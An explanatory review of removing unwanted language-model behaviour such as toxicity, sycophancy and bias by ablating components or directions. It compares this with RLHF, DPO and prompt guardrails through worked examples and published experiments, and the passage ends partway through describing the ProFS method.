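# Removing unwanted behaviour from language models by ablating components, compared with RLHF and prompt guardrails

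## Three ways to stop a model doing something: removing parts, training and instructing

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents. Along with grammar and facts, it learns behaviour that nobody wants in a finished product, such as insulting people, flattering the user, or treating job applicants differently by race and sex. Developers seldom want to delete the knowledge behind such behaviour. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, for example, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) say that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half of its answers.

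Developers usually try to stop unwanted behaviour in a language model by training it further on human judgements, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or by putting written instructions, often called guardrails, before the conversation. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, suggests a third method called ablation, in which researchers find the internal parts that produce the behaviour and switch them off.

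Ablating "safety behaviour" can mean disabling a model's safeguards, such as its refusal of dangerous requests, which a separate literature covers. It can also mean removing unwanted behaviour, and the comparison with RLHF and guardrails only makes sense in this second sense. The question is whether developers can remove unwanted behaviour instead of training the model to behave well, and whether removal leaves the rest of the model more intact than RLHF or guardrails do.

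### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard picture of how they work inside. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position in the text is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back in, so what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless some component adds its negative. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into probabilities for the next token.

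Each layer contains two kinds of component. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on one position at a time and consists of many units, the MLP neurons. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the heads as mostly routing and combining information, and the MLPs as often transforming it and retrieving facts. Leaving aside a rescaling step, they write the residual stream after layer ℓ as a sum:

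h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector for the token itself, Attn_k is the combined output of the heads in layer k, and MLP_k is the output of that layer's feed-forward block. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can delete one term and run the model without it. But later components take the earlier outputs as their input, so deleting a term in layer 3 also changes what layers 4 and 5 compute.

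Many of these experiments use GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers, each containing 12 heads and one MLP block. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) represents it as a graph of 158 nodes: the 144 heads, the 12 MLP blocks, the input and the output. The graph has 11,611 connections, because every component can use the output of everything before it.

### Switching a component off

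Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, while mean ablation uses the component's average output over a large sample of text.

The choice of replacement value matters. Suppose that one number in a component's output always lies between 5 and 7, so later components have only ever received values in that range. Setting the number to 6 gives them a typical value that no longer varies with the input. Setting it to 0 gives them a value they never received in training, and Li and colleagues point out that such an unusual value can itself act as a strong signal.

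In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson divide the harm from ablating a component into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component supplied. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put the model into a state that makes no sense. For each component, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm and compared it with the usual choices. They tested this in GPT-2 Small on a small grammatical task, working out which of two named people receives an object. For the median component, the best constant caused only 11.1% of the harm caused by zero ablation and 33.0% of the harm caused by mean ablation. On this task, then, most of the harm from the usual methods came from a badly chosen replacement rather than the loss of the component. The result may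 not hold to the same extent on other tasks, but it is a reason for caution when a study zeroes a component and reports heavy losses.

Ablation can also target a single connection between components rather than a whole component. Suppose head A feeds heads B and C, and only the route through B contributes to the unwanted behaviour. Ablating the connection from A to B means computing B as though A had output zero, or its average output, while C still receives A's real output. Li and colleagues prefer to ablate connections because a single component often has several unrelated functions, and removing the whole component disables all of them.

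### Removing a direction

Single neurons also tend to respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for a direction instead, meaning a fixed combination of the vector's entries whose value rises and falls with the presence of some concept. They often run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the concept, such as résumés with men's names and the same résumés with women's names. They then average the internal vectors for each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length one to get a unit vector d.

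Direction removal then subtracts from each internal vector h the part that lies along d:

h' = h − (h·d)d

The product h·d measures how far h extends along d. Take h = (3, 4) and d = (1, 0). Then h·d = 3, the part to subtract is (3, 0), and the result is (0, 4). A second vector, (1, 4), differs from h only along d, so it also becomes (0, 4), and the two can no longer be distinguished.

Zero may be an unnatural value here too, and an affine version of the method deals with this by moving the part along d to an average value b instead:

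h' = h − (h·d)d + b·d

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, set b to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If one group averages 1 along d and the other 3, then b = 2, and both (3, 4) and (1, 4) become (2, 4). This removes the distinction as completely as zeroing does, but keeps the vector close to what later layers normally receive. They chose this affine version because plain zeroing left some of their models unable to give a valid answer in preliminary trials.

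Neither version guarantees that the concept is gone. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls a behaviour may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept, and subtracting that direction does not change the others.

### Steering and retraining

Papers on editing models often use "ablation", "steering" and "fine-tuning" loosely, and results for one say little about another.

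Steering adds a vector to the internal state while the model runs, h' = h + αv, where v is the chosen vector and α sets the strength. The weights, the numbers fixed in training, do not change. Steering shifts every state by the same amount, whereas removing a direction sets every state's component along it to zero. For example, adding (−3, 0) to (3, 4) gives (0, 4), the same result as removing the direction d = (1, 0). But adding (−3, 0) to (1, 4) gives (−2, 4), while removal would again give (0, 4). After steering, the two vectors still differ by 2 along d, as they did before, so the information survives.

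Researchers also steer a model by amplifying or damping the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a sparse set of features, many of which people can interpret. Holding a feature at zero for every input is closer to ablation, even if a paper calls it steering.

Fine-tuning continues the model's training and changes its weights. Full fine-tuning can change any weight, while localised fine-tuning trains only the components that seem responsible for the unwanted behaviour and freezes the rest. Like ablation, localised fine-tuning requires finding the right components, but they keep working afterwards and may learn something new, whereas ablation can only remove information.

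A method still counts as ablation when an algorithm chooses what to remove. Li and colleagues use gradient descent, the ordinary training procedure for neural networks, to decide which connections to cut, but they freeze the weights and adjust only the list of cuts.

### Training on human preferences

RLHF usually starts from a model that has already been fine-tuned on good example answers. Rafailov and colleagues describe the rest of the procedure as follows.

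1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Many repetitions yield a set of preference pairs.
2. The developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score. They fit it so that the gap between two scores predicts the person's choice. Under the standard formula, a gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 3 to a 95% chance.
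3. They then train the language model, by reinforcement learning, to maximise

average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the starting model, and is zero when the two agree. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training without this penalty may favour answers that are not good but score well because of the reward model's mistakes. The penalty also keeps the answers varied.

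The objective has an exact solution, in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). Suppose that a polite and an insulting answer were equally likely before training, and that the polite one has a reward 2 points higher. With β = 1, the polite answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the insult, and with β = 0.5, about 55 times. The insult becomes rare, but its probability never reaches zero for any finite reward. A real training run only approximates this solution. The solution also covers only output probabilities, so we can't infer from it what happens to the components that used to produce insults.

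Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses this solution to train the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

RLHF teaches a model how to behave only through examples. If no labeller ever compares a biased hiring decision with an unbiased one, the reward doesn't directly target hiring bias, and any improvement has to come from generalising from other examples.

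### Writing an instruction

A prompt guardrail is a written instruction that tells the model what not to do. It usually sits in the system prompt, the text that a developer places before the user's first message. No special mechanism enforces it, so it relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions. Rafailov and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that models fine-tuned on instructions paired with suitable answers also follow instructions that were not in the training set. The model processes the guardrail like any other text, and attention heads carry information from its words to later positions, where it influences the answer.

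This makes guardrails easy to use. A developer can write one in a minute, change it the next day, and use it on a commercial model whose weights are secret, which the developer could not ablate. But everything in the model that produced the unwanted behaviour is still in place, and the instruction has to override whatever else the prompt contains. Karvonen and Marks contrast the two approaches in hiring. One of their guardrails reminds the model of the laws against discrimination, which amounts to asking it to disregard race and sex, while their internal edit is meant to stop the model from using that information at all.

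### Efficacy and specificity

Saying that a method "works" runs together two separate achievements. Li and colleagues give the problem a formal statement that keeps them apart. They define a behaviour as a distribution D of texts on which the model M has low loss, below some threshold K. Loss is the usual measure of prediction error, and it is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. A model that predicts abusive comments well has, in this sense, the behaviour of abusive writing. Removing the behaviour means producing a new model M* such that:

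- the loss of M* on D is above K (efficacy);
- for every behaviour D' that is completely disjoint from D, the loss of M* on D' is no higher than that of M (specificity).

Completely disjoint means that no text which can occur under D can occur under D'.

The definition is clear, but it can't be fully tested because nobody can check every disjoint behaviour. Researchers instead pick a few and hope that these represent the rest. Li and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web text, both alone and preceded by toxic text, since incoherence after an insult seemed a likely side effect. The definition also doesn't protect behaviour that overlaps with the target. For example, a moderator's report that quotes an insult to condemn it shares text with the insult, so a method could ruin such reports and still satisfy the definition. This is a serious gap for sycophancy and bias, where good and bad behaviour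 often use the same words.

Barez and colleagues define specificity as the size of an ablation's effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed sizes of its effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. If an ablation changes the target score by 0.6 and two control scores by 0.1 each, its specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The figure depends on which controls the researcher picks, and adding controls can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

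Neither number is very useful without the other, because an edit that does nothing satisfies Li and colleagues' second condition, and a model that outputs random characters satisfies the first. A fair comparison of ablation, RLHF and a guardrail would set each to the same efficacy and then measure the collateral damage, meaning the loss of abilities or conduct that the intervention was not supposed to affect. If one method halves the toxic output and another nearly eliminates it, the milder one will often look more precise just because it did less.

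### What the capability tests measure

Studies mostly estimate collateral damage with a handful of standard measures, and each has blind spots.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among 20 tokens. A rise in loss from 3.00 to 3.05 takes perplexity from about 20.1 to 21.1. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and detects general disruption well. But because it is averaged over a lot of ordinary text, it may barely change when a model loses an uncommon skill entirely. It can also mislead in the other direction, since a model trained to write like an assistant may predict web pages less well but be just as useful.

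MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) tests knowledge and some reasoning with four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Guessing scores about 25%, so a fall from 75% to 70% removes a tenth of the model's score above chance. The model only has to pick a letter, so it may still score well even if it can no longer write a coherent paragraph.

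GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. The model has to write out its working, and one mistake usually makes the answer wrong, so the test can detect damage that MMLU misses. It mostly covers arithmetic, and the strongest current models score so close to full marks that testing them on it reveals little. The test set has 1,319 problems, which means that at 75% accuracy the sampling error is more than one percentage point. A reported one-point drop may therefore be due to chance.

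To rate coherence, a person or, more often, another language model scores the edited model's answers for fluency and sense. This catches the repetition and gibberish that overly strong edits produce. A fluent but false answer can still get the highest score, and scores from two studies are hard to compare when the studies use different judges or give them different instructions.

All four test ability, so a model could score as well as before on each and still have become ruder, more evasive or more inclined to agree with whatever the user believes. Only a test of that specific behaviour would reveal the change.

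## Why removing a part might be more precise than training, and why it might not

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in a model, while ablation only switches parts off. Li and colleagues argue that this restriction should make ablation more specific, because switching off a few parts allows too little freedom to memorise the training examples and leaves the rest of the model's structure in place.

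### Too few choices to memorise the examples

The first argument starts from a flaw in the training objective. To remove a behaviour, Li and colleagues look for the change that minimises

loss on ordinary text − α · loss on examples of the behaviour

where α sets how much weight the removal gets. The trouble is that ordinary web text contains some of the same behaviour. If the target is abuse, the objective rewards a model for failing to predict the abusive comments on the list, but also for predicting the abusive passages in the web text. A model with enough freedom can do both by memorising the listed comments and doing badly only on those. It would score well in training and still be abusive.

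GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, enough to memorise a small set of comments. A mask, the list of which connections to keep and which to cut, can store far less information. One of Li and colleagues' masks cuts 12 of the model's 11,611 connections. Specifying which 12 takes about 133 bits, as much as 17 typed characters. A list that short cannot store a collection of comments, so if cutting those connections makes the model worse at predicting the comments, the model probably uses them for other abusive text too. For the same reason, the method should need only a few examples of the behaviour, although it still needs plenty of ordinary text to detect damage.

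This lack of freedom is also a drawback when no set of cuts separates abuse from, say, informal English, because fine-tuning might create that separation but ablation can't. Ablation's advantage also shrinks when developers restrict fine-tuning, for instance by stopping it early, as Li and colleagues did in their comparison.

### What a cut leaves in place

Even light fine-tuning might reorganise how a model reaches its answers, which would invalidate much of what researchers had learned about its internals. Ablation leaves the remaining weights unchanged. Li and colleagues add that ablation is unlikely to give the model new knowledge, because it strictly reduces the information available to later components. They present this as a conceptual advantage, not a measured result.

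When one component is ablated, others whose weights haven't changed may still compute something they never computed before, because of the spoofing that Li and Janson describe.

A list of 12 cuts is also easy to inspect and reverse. A developer can restore one connection at a time to see which cut caused a side effect. Reloading the old weights fully undoes fine-tuning too, but there is usually no simple way to undo only the harmful part. The list shows where the cuts are, but not what information those connections carried.

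### One part, several functions

Removing a part of a model is precise only if that part has a separate function, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each serves several functions. One explanation is superposition, in which a model can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions because the concepts' directions overlap.

Removing one concept's direction can make others harder to tell apart, as an example with three concepts in two dimensions shows. Suppose their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Removing the first direction turns the other two into (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87). Each can still be represented on its own, but they are now exact opposites, so a text that contains both concepts in equal strength produces (0, 0), as if it contained neither. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and the overlap between any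 two concepts is usually much smaller, but there are also far more concepts.

Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to the logits of insults and 0.5 to the logits of medical vocabulary. Logits are the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Adding 2.0 to a word's logit makes it about 7.4 times as likely relative to words whose logits don't change, and adding 0.5 makes it about 1.6 times as likely. Ablating the neuron removes both effects. On the specificity measure of Barez and colleagues, with medical vocabulary as the only control, the ablation scores 2.0/2.5, or 80%. Despite this fairly high score, it could be a poor choice for a model that drafts medical notes.

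Fine-tuning could, in principle, change the neuron's outgoing weights to remove the 2.0 effect and keep the 0.5 effect. Cutting a connection instead of the whole neuron helps only if the two effects pass through different connections. If the neuron affects both sets of words directly through the output, both effects pass through the same connection.

SAE features reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), a study of steering models towards particular languages, cautions that these features are more interpretable than raw neurons but not perfectly separate, so even a sparse edit can affect several functions. Developers can also train a model to keep chosen material in separable parts (see "Training a model with removal in mind").

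### Other parts compensate

A model may also have several parts that can produce the same behaviour. In a second invented example, head A adds 2.0 to the score of an unwanted word and head B, in a later layer, adds 1.0, for a total of 3.0. A researcher ablates A and expects the score to fall to 1.0. But A's output was part of B's input, and without it B adds 2.2. The score falls by only 0.8, so the word becomes about 2.2 times less likely relative to other words, instead of the expected 7.4 times.

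The test also ranks the heads wrongly. A comes before B, so ablating B alone doesn't change A's output, and the score falls by the full 1.0. B therefore looks more important than A, although A contributes twice as much in the intact model.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time, replacing its output with the output it produced on other prompts (resample ablation). In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the lost score.

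They found two processes behind this. Sometimes a later attention layer increased its contribution, as head B does in the example. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less once the ablated layer no longer raised it. Dropout can't explain this compensation, because the model was trained without it. Dropout randomly disables units during training, which favours networks that can work without them.

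Removing a whole layer is imprecise. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families and tested the models on ordinary text. They found self-repair there too, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens, later components overcorrected, and the model predicted the right word better without the head.

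Part of the effect comes from how the model rescales the residual stream. Before it computes the final scores, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling made up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

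Individual neurons accounted for some of the remaining compensation. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP layer that compensated most replaced at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases. But the compensating neurons changed with the prompt. For a head in the much smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A developer therefore can't count on preventing compensation by also removing a short, fixed list of neurons.

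More recent models may compensate in further ways. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that each layer partly cancels the output of the layer before it in five of seven open-weight families: Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often supplied some of it instead, especially early in the network. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that the replacement may come from other kinds of self-repair. GPT-2, which many ablation experiments use, did not show the cancellation, so results from it may not carry over to newer models.

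None of these studies measured self-repair of an unwanted behaviour, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how much sycophancy would survive a cut. How much self-repair matters also depends on how researchers choose the cuts. Li and colleagues' search scores a mask by the model's final output, which already includes any self-repair on the texts they use. Such a search may have to cut more connections to overcome self-repair, which increases the risk of collateral damage. Self-repair is more misleading for researchers who test components one at a time or measure each component's contribution in the intact model. A backup that was inactive on the search texts may also still produce the behaviour on other texts, which is one possible explanation for the identity claim that resurfaces after a cut in "Experiments that remove sycophancy and other assistant habits".

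### Where a behaviour appears and where an edit works

Removing a part can be precise only if researchers can find the right one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, calls causal interventions such as ablation the gold standard for finding such parts. Sometimes the target is very narrow. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) examined AI agents that ask the user a question when they should act. In each of five model families, shifting a single coordinate of the internal state at one site turned most of these questions into actions, including all 24 in the test of Microsoft's Phi-4. Shifts in random directions at the same site changed none.

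That result comes from steering, so it doesn't show that ablating the same site would work as cleanly. The site also lay at a different depth in each family. A probe, a simple classifier trained on internal activity, could detect the decision in layers well before the one where changing it affected the outcome. Finding information about a behaviour in a layer therefore doesn't show that ablating components there would work.

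Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption directly for facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly, and located each one by causal tracing:

1. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which it gave "Seattle" a probability of 92%.
2. They added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which cut the probability to 0.1%.
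3. They copied internal vectors from the first run into the second, a few layers at a time, and measured how much of the probability returned. The layers that restored most of it seemed to hold the fact.

Hase and colleagues then replaced each fact with a false one by editing a single MLP layer, and repeated this at nine layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%. They also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a behaviour. Tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that many layers can store a fact, so an edit in one layer can override what others store.

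The result is a serious problem for localised fine-tuning, where researchers find components with one operation and then change them with another. It is less of a problem for ablation, because the search and the final edit can be the same operation. Li and colleagues, for example, trained their mask by cutting connections, so the cuts had already been tried during training. Hase and colleagues warn that their findings, from short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters, may not hold for other knowledge or larger models.

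Later evidence is mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked words. In LLaDA, the layers that seemed to hold facts were also the best ones to edit (a correlation of 0.98), but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33. These figures compare whole layers, so even the high one doesn't show that tracing can find the best place to edit a particular fact. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, reports 2025 work in which targeting the supposed location of knowledge did not cause unlearning to succeed. It also notes that many tests of localisation are circular. Researchers have no independent record of where a trained model stores something, so checking one method against another only shows whether the two agree.

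Trying a weak version of an intervention may predict its effects better than locating the behaviour more precisely. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a steering vector would shift a chosen answer without damaging related knowledge or general abilities. For Qwen3-1.7B, predictions from basic information about the question and the method scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding measures of how clearly the answer was localised didn't change the score. Adding the model's response to a much weaker version of the same intervention raised it to 0.78. They measured the probabilities of given answers, not generated text, and didn't test ablation. But a researcher could run a similar trial with ablation by mixing a component's real output with its replacement value before cutting it completely.

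### The replacement value changes the suspects

Even when researchers locate parts by ablation, the result depends on what they replace each part's output with. Suppose a head produces almost the same output for every text, and later layers rely on this constant. The head looks irrelevant under mean ablation, because replacing its output with the average changes almost nothing. Zero ablation removes the constant and may ruin the prediction, which makes the head look essential. Optimal ablation, Li and Janson's method of replacing the output with the least harmful constant, would also make the head look irrelevant, because the constant it already produces does almost no harm.

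The texts used for the average also matter. If a researcher averages a head's output over abusive comments, the average keeps whatever those comments have in common, possibly including the signal that the text is abusive. Averaging over ordinary web text would remove most of that signal.

Li and Janson also measured how much the ranking of components in GPT-2 Small changes with the ablation method on their two-name task. They got a reference ranking by replacing each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information and little else. The correlation with this ranking, where 1 means the same order, was 0.59 for zero ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

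Zero ablation can make a component appear to do the opposite of what it does. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found cases where zeroing a head that supported the correct word raised that word's score, purely because of the rescaling step. A researcher who looked only at the output would conclude that the head had been lowering the score.

The masks for toxic text also differ, with Li and colleagues' search cutting 12 connections under zero ablation and 84 under mean ablation. They gave removal slightly less weight in the mean-ablation search, so the replacement value may not explain the whole difference. Still, it would be a mistake to call either set of connections the toxicity circuit.

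*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component's importance in the running model doesn't show that its own weights implement the capability. The component may only pass on what earlier ones computed, and removing it would then also block anything else it passes on.

### A cut makes no exceptions

A fixed ablation applies to every input, including those where the behaviour is wanted. A novelist may need a character to insult someone, and a model should agree with a user who is right. If the same components produce both the good and the bad uses of a behaviour, ablating them removes both, because ablation adds no mechanism for distinguishing them.

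RLHF can teach a model when a behaviour is acceptable, because labellers can prefer the insult in a novel and the polite answer in a customer service chat. A developer can add a sentence stating the exception to a prompt guardrail, though the model may not follow it. They could also apply the ablation only when a classifier flags the input, but someone would then have to train the classifier on examples of acceptable and unacceptable cases. Ablation is at less of a disadvantage for behaviour that is wrong in nearly every context, such as marking down a job applicant because of race.

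## Experiments that remove toxic text

Toxic text is a convenient test for removal methods because classifiers can score thousands of completions with little compute. Li and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2023 on GPT-2 Small, which was already four years old. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but later studies have the same measurement problems.

### Twelve cuts in GPT-2 Small

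Li and colleagues used 10,000 samples of web pages as ordinary text. Their toxic examples were comments from the Politically Incorrect board of the forum 4chan that scored above 0.9 out of 1 on Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier.

Nobody could try every combination of 11,611 connections, so they gave each connection a weight w between 0 and 1. If component A feeds component B, then B receives

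w · (A's real output) + (1 − w) · (replacement value)

At w = 1 the connection is intact, and at w = 0 it is cut. All weights start at 1, and gradient descent then adjusts them to minimise

loss on ordinary text − α · loss on toxic text + λ · penalty for cuts

This adds a penalty for cuts to the removal objective described earlier. In the search that led to 12 cuts, α was 0.2, which means that a rise of 1 in toxic loss was worth a rise of 0.2 in ordinary loss. The penalty keeps the number of cuts small. Its strength λ grows during training, so the search first finds cuts that work and then restores the ones it can do without. At the end, every weight at or below a threshold becomes a cut and every other weight becomes 1. (The penalty formula printed for this experiment adds up the weights of the connections, which would encourage more cuts, so it is probably a misprint.)

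The researchers also tried the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Using 30 examples of the digit 3, they cut 400 of its roughly 38,000 connections. Accuracy on new 3s fell from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%.

The cuts removed toxic text less completely. The table compares them with three baselines. Fine-tuning trains all the weights on the same objective, without the penalty. Task arithmetic trains a copy of the model on toxic text, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. Gradient ascent trains the model only to predict toxic text badly. The toxicity column gives the average score, from 0 to 1, that the classifier Detoxify assigned to completions of toxic prompts.

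| Model | Toxicity of completions | Loss on toxic text | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text that follows toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 4.954 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 5.027 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 4.895 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.351 | 5.357 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.009 | 11.817 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
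| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 21.339 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Twelve cuts reduced toxicity by just over a quarter, and 84 cuts reduced it by 38%. (The paper's text gives the starting score as 0.458, not 0.453.) On the prompts that had produced the most toxic completions, average toxicity fell from 0.944 to 0.567 with 12 cuts and to 0.441 with 84.

Fine-tuning removed nearly all the measured toxicity, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before. But when that text followed an insult, the model's perplexity on it rose from about 100 to about 1,600. The model seems to have learned to predict any text badly after abuse. The 12 cuts barely changed this perplexity from the original model's level.

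Fine-tuning removed far more toxicity, so this isn't a comparison at equal efficacy. A smaller α or an earlier stop might have done less damage, but Li and colleagues report only one fine-tuned model for this objective. The fine-tuned model's toxicity score may also be misleadingly good, since a model that writes gibberish scores low too. Gradient ascent scored 0.015, but the resulting model predicts ordinary text worse than an even guess over GPT-2's whole vocabulary, which would give a loss of about 10.8.

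Task arithmetic is a fairer comparison because it reduced toxicity by a similar amount. It raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.163, while the 12 cuts raised it by 0.016. On ordinary text that follows toxic text, the increases were 0.114 and 0.006. This is the experiment's best evidence that cutting is more specific than retraining, although task arithmetic is a fairly crude form of retraining. Li and colleagues' table shows that task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more than the cuts did, which contradicts their claim that the cuts beat it on every measure.

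The cuts hardly changed the loss on toxic text. It rose from 4.954 to 5.027 with 12 cuts and fell to 4.895 with 84, so the model with 84 cuts predicts abusive comments slightly better than the original does. Under the paper's definition, a behaviour is removed only if the loss on it rises above a threshold. Li and colleagues set that threshold at 5 for toxic text that the original model predicts well. On that text, 12 cuts raised the average loss only from 4.435 to 4.486, so by this standard they did not remove the behaviour.

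The two measures probably give different results because loss is an average over every token in a comment, and most tokens in an abusive comment are ordinary words. A classifier may flag a comment because of a single slur. The cuts made GPT-2 write fewer such words, but it could still predict abusive comments about as well as before.

### Zeroing neurons and damping them

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, worked with larger models, from 1.5 to 40 billion parameters, and with the units of the feed-forward blocks instead of connections. They first looked for units that respond to toxic text:

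1. They ran each model on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions and recorded each unit's strongest response to each comment.
2. For each unit, they calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a random toxic comment produces a stronger response than a random non-toxic one. A value of 0.5 means that the unit's response doesn't distinguish them, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.
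3. They multiplied the output of every unit with an AUROC above 0.5 by 2 · (1 − AUROC) and left the others alone.

A unit with an AUROC of 0.6 keeps 80% of its output, and one with 0.75 keeps half. This method, called AurA, needs no tuning. Developers can build the scaling into the weights, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

AurA dampens units rather than ablating them, since even the units most sensitive to toxic text keep some of their signal. Suau and colleagues also tested ablation by setting the outputs of the top-ranked units to zero. They measured toxicity as the probability that a classifier labels at least one of 25 short completions of a prompt as toxic, and capability as the average score on five tests of common sense, general knowledge and truthfulness. Each cell below gives the value for the original model, then with zeroing, then with AurA.

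| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 0.333 / 0.290 / 0.187 | 5.98 / 6.04 / 6.32 | 47.9 / 48.2 / 46.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 / 0.346 / 0.180 | 9.00 / 8.99 / 9.52 | 50.4 / 50.7 / 48.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 / 0.131 / 0.218 | 5.98 / 7.92 / 7.96 | 52.9 / 48.9 / 53.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 / 0.103 / 0.173 | 6.24 / 6.78 / 6.96 | 57.3 / 56.9 / 57.2 |

Zeroing units did little to reduce toxicity in MPT-7B and Falcon-7B. The number of units had to stay small, because zeroing more than about 2,000 in MPT-7B raised both perplexity and toxicity. Zeroing every unit that AurA would damp pushed perplexity above 1,000. Damping worked on far more units without breaking the model. Damping randomly chosen units raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, so the ranking had picked out units that matter for toxic text.

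In Mistral-7B, though, zeroing removed more toxicity than damping and raised perplexity less. It also removed more in Llama 2, at about the same perplexity, but capability fell by four points. Suau and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from SwiGLU, a feed-forward design in which one set of units controls how much of another set's output passes through. Many later models also use SwiGLU, so zeroing may not fail in them as it did in older models. However, Suau and colleagues tuned the number of zeroed units for each model, choosing the number that gave the lowest toxicity while raising perplexity by less than 2, and did not tune AurA in this way.

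AurA also comes closer than the 12 cuts to meeting Li and colleagues' definition of removal. In Mistral-7B, it raised perplexity on toxic comments from about 168 to 299, an increase of 0.58 in loss, while raising the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.11.

The study does not compare AurA with RLHF or DPO. Its main trained baseline is DExperts, which uses two extra models, one fine-tuned on hateful text and one on harmless text, to adjust the probability of each word. In GPT-2 XL, DExperts reduced toxicity from 0.382 to 0.321 and raised perplexity by 1.48. AurA reduced toxicity to 0.289 and lowered perplexity by 0.96.

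### Removing toxic directions, compared with DPO

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, compared removal with preference training directly. Their method, ProFS, removes several directions at once from the weights:

1. They run the model on pairs of texts, one toxic and one not, and subtract the internal vectors of the second from those of the first.
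2. From each difference they remove the part that lies along the average vector of the non-toxic texts. This average mostly represents punctuation and very common words.
3. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions that account for most of what remains. They keep the top k of these, v_1 to v_k, with k = 2 for GPT-2 Medium and k = 10 for larger models.
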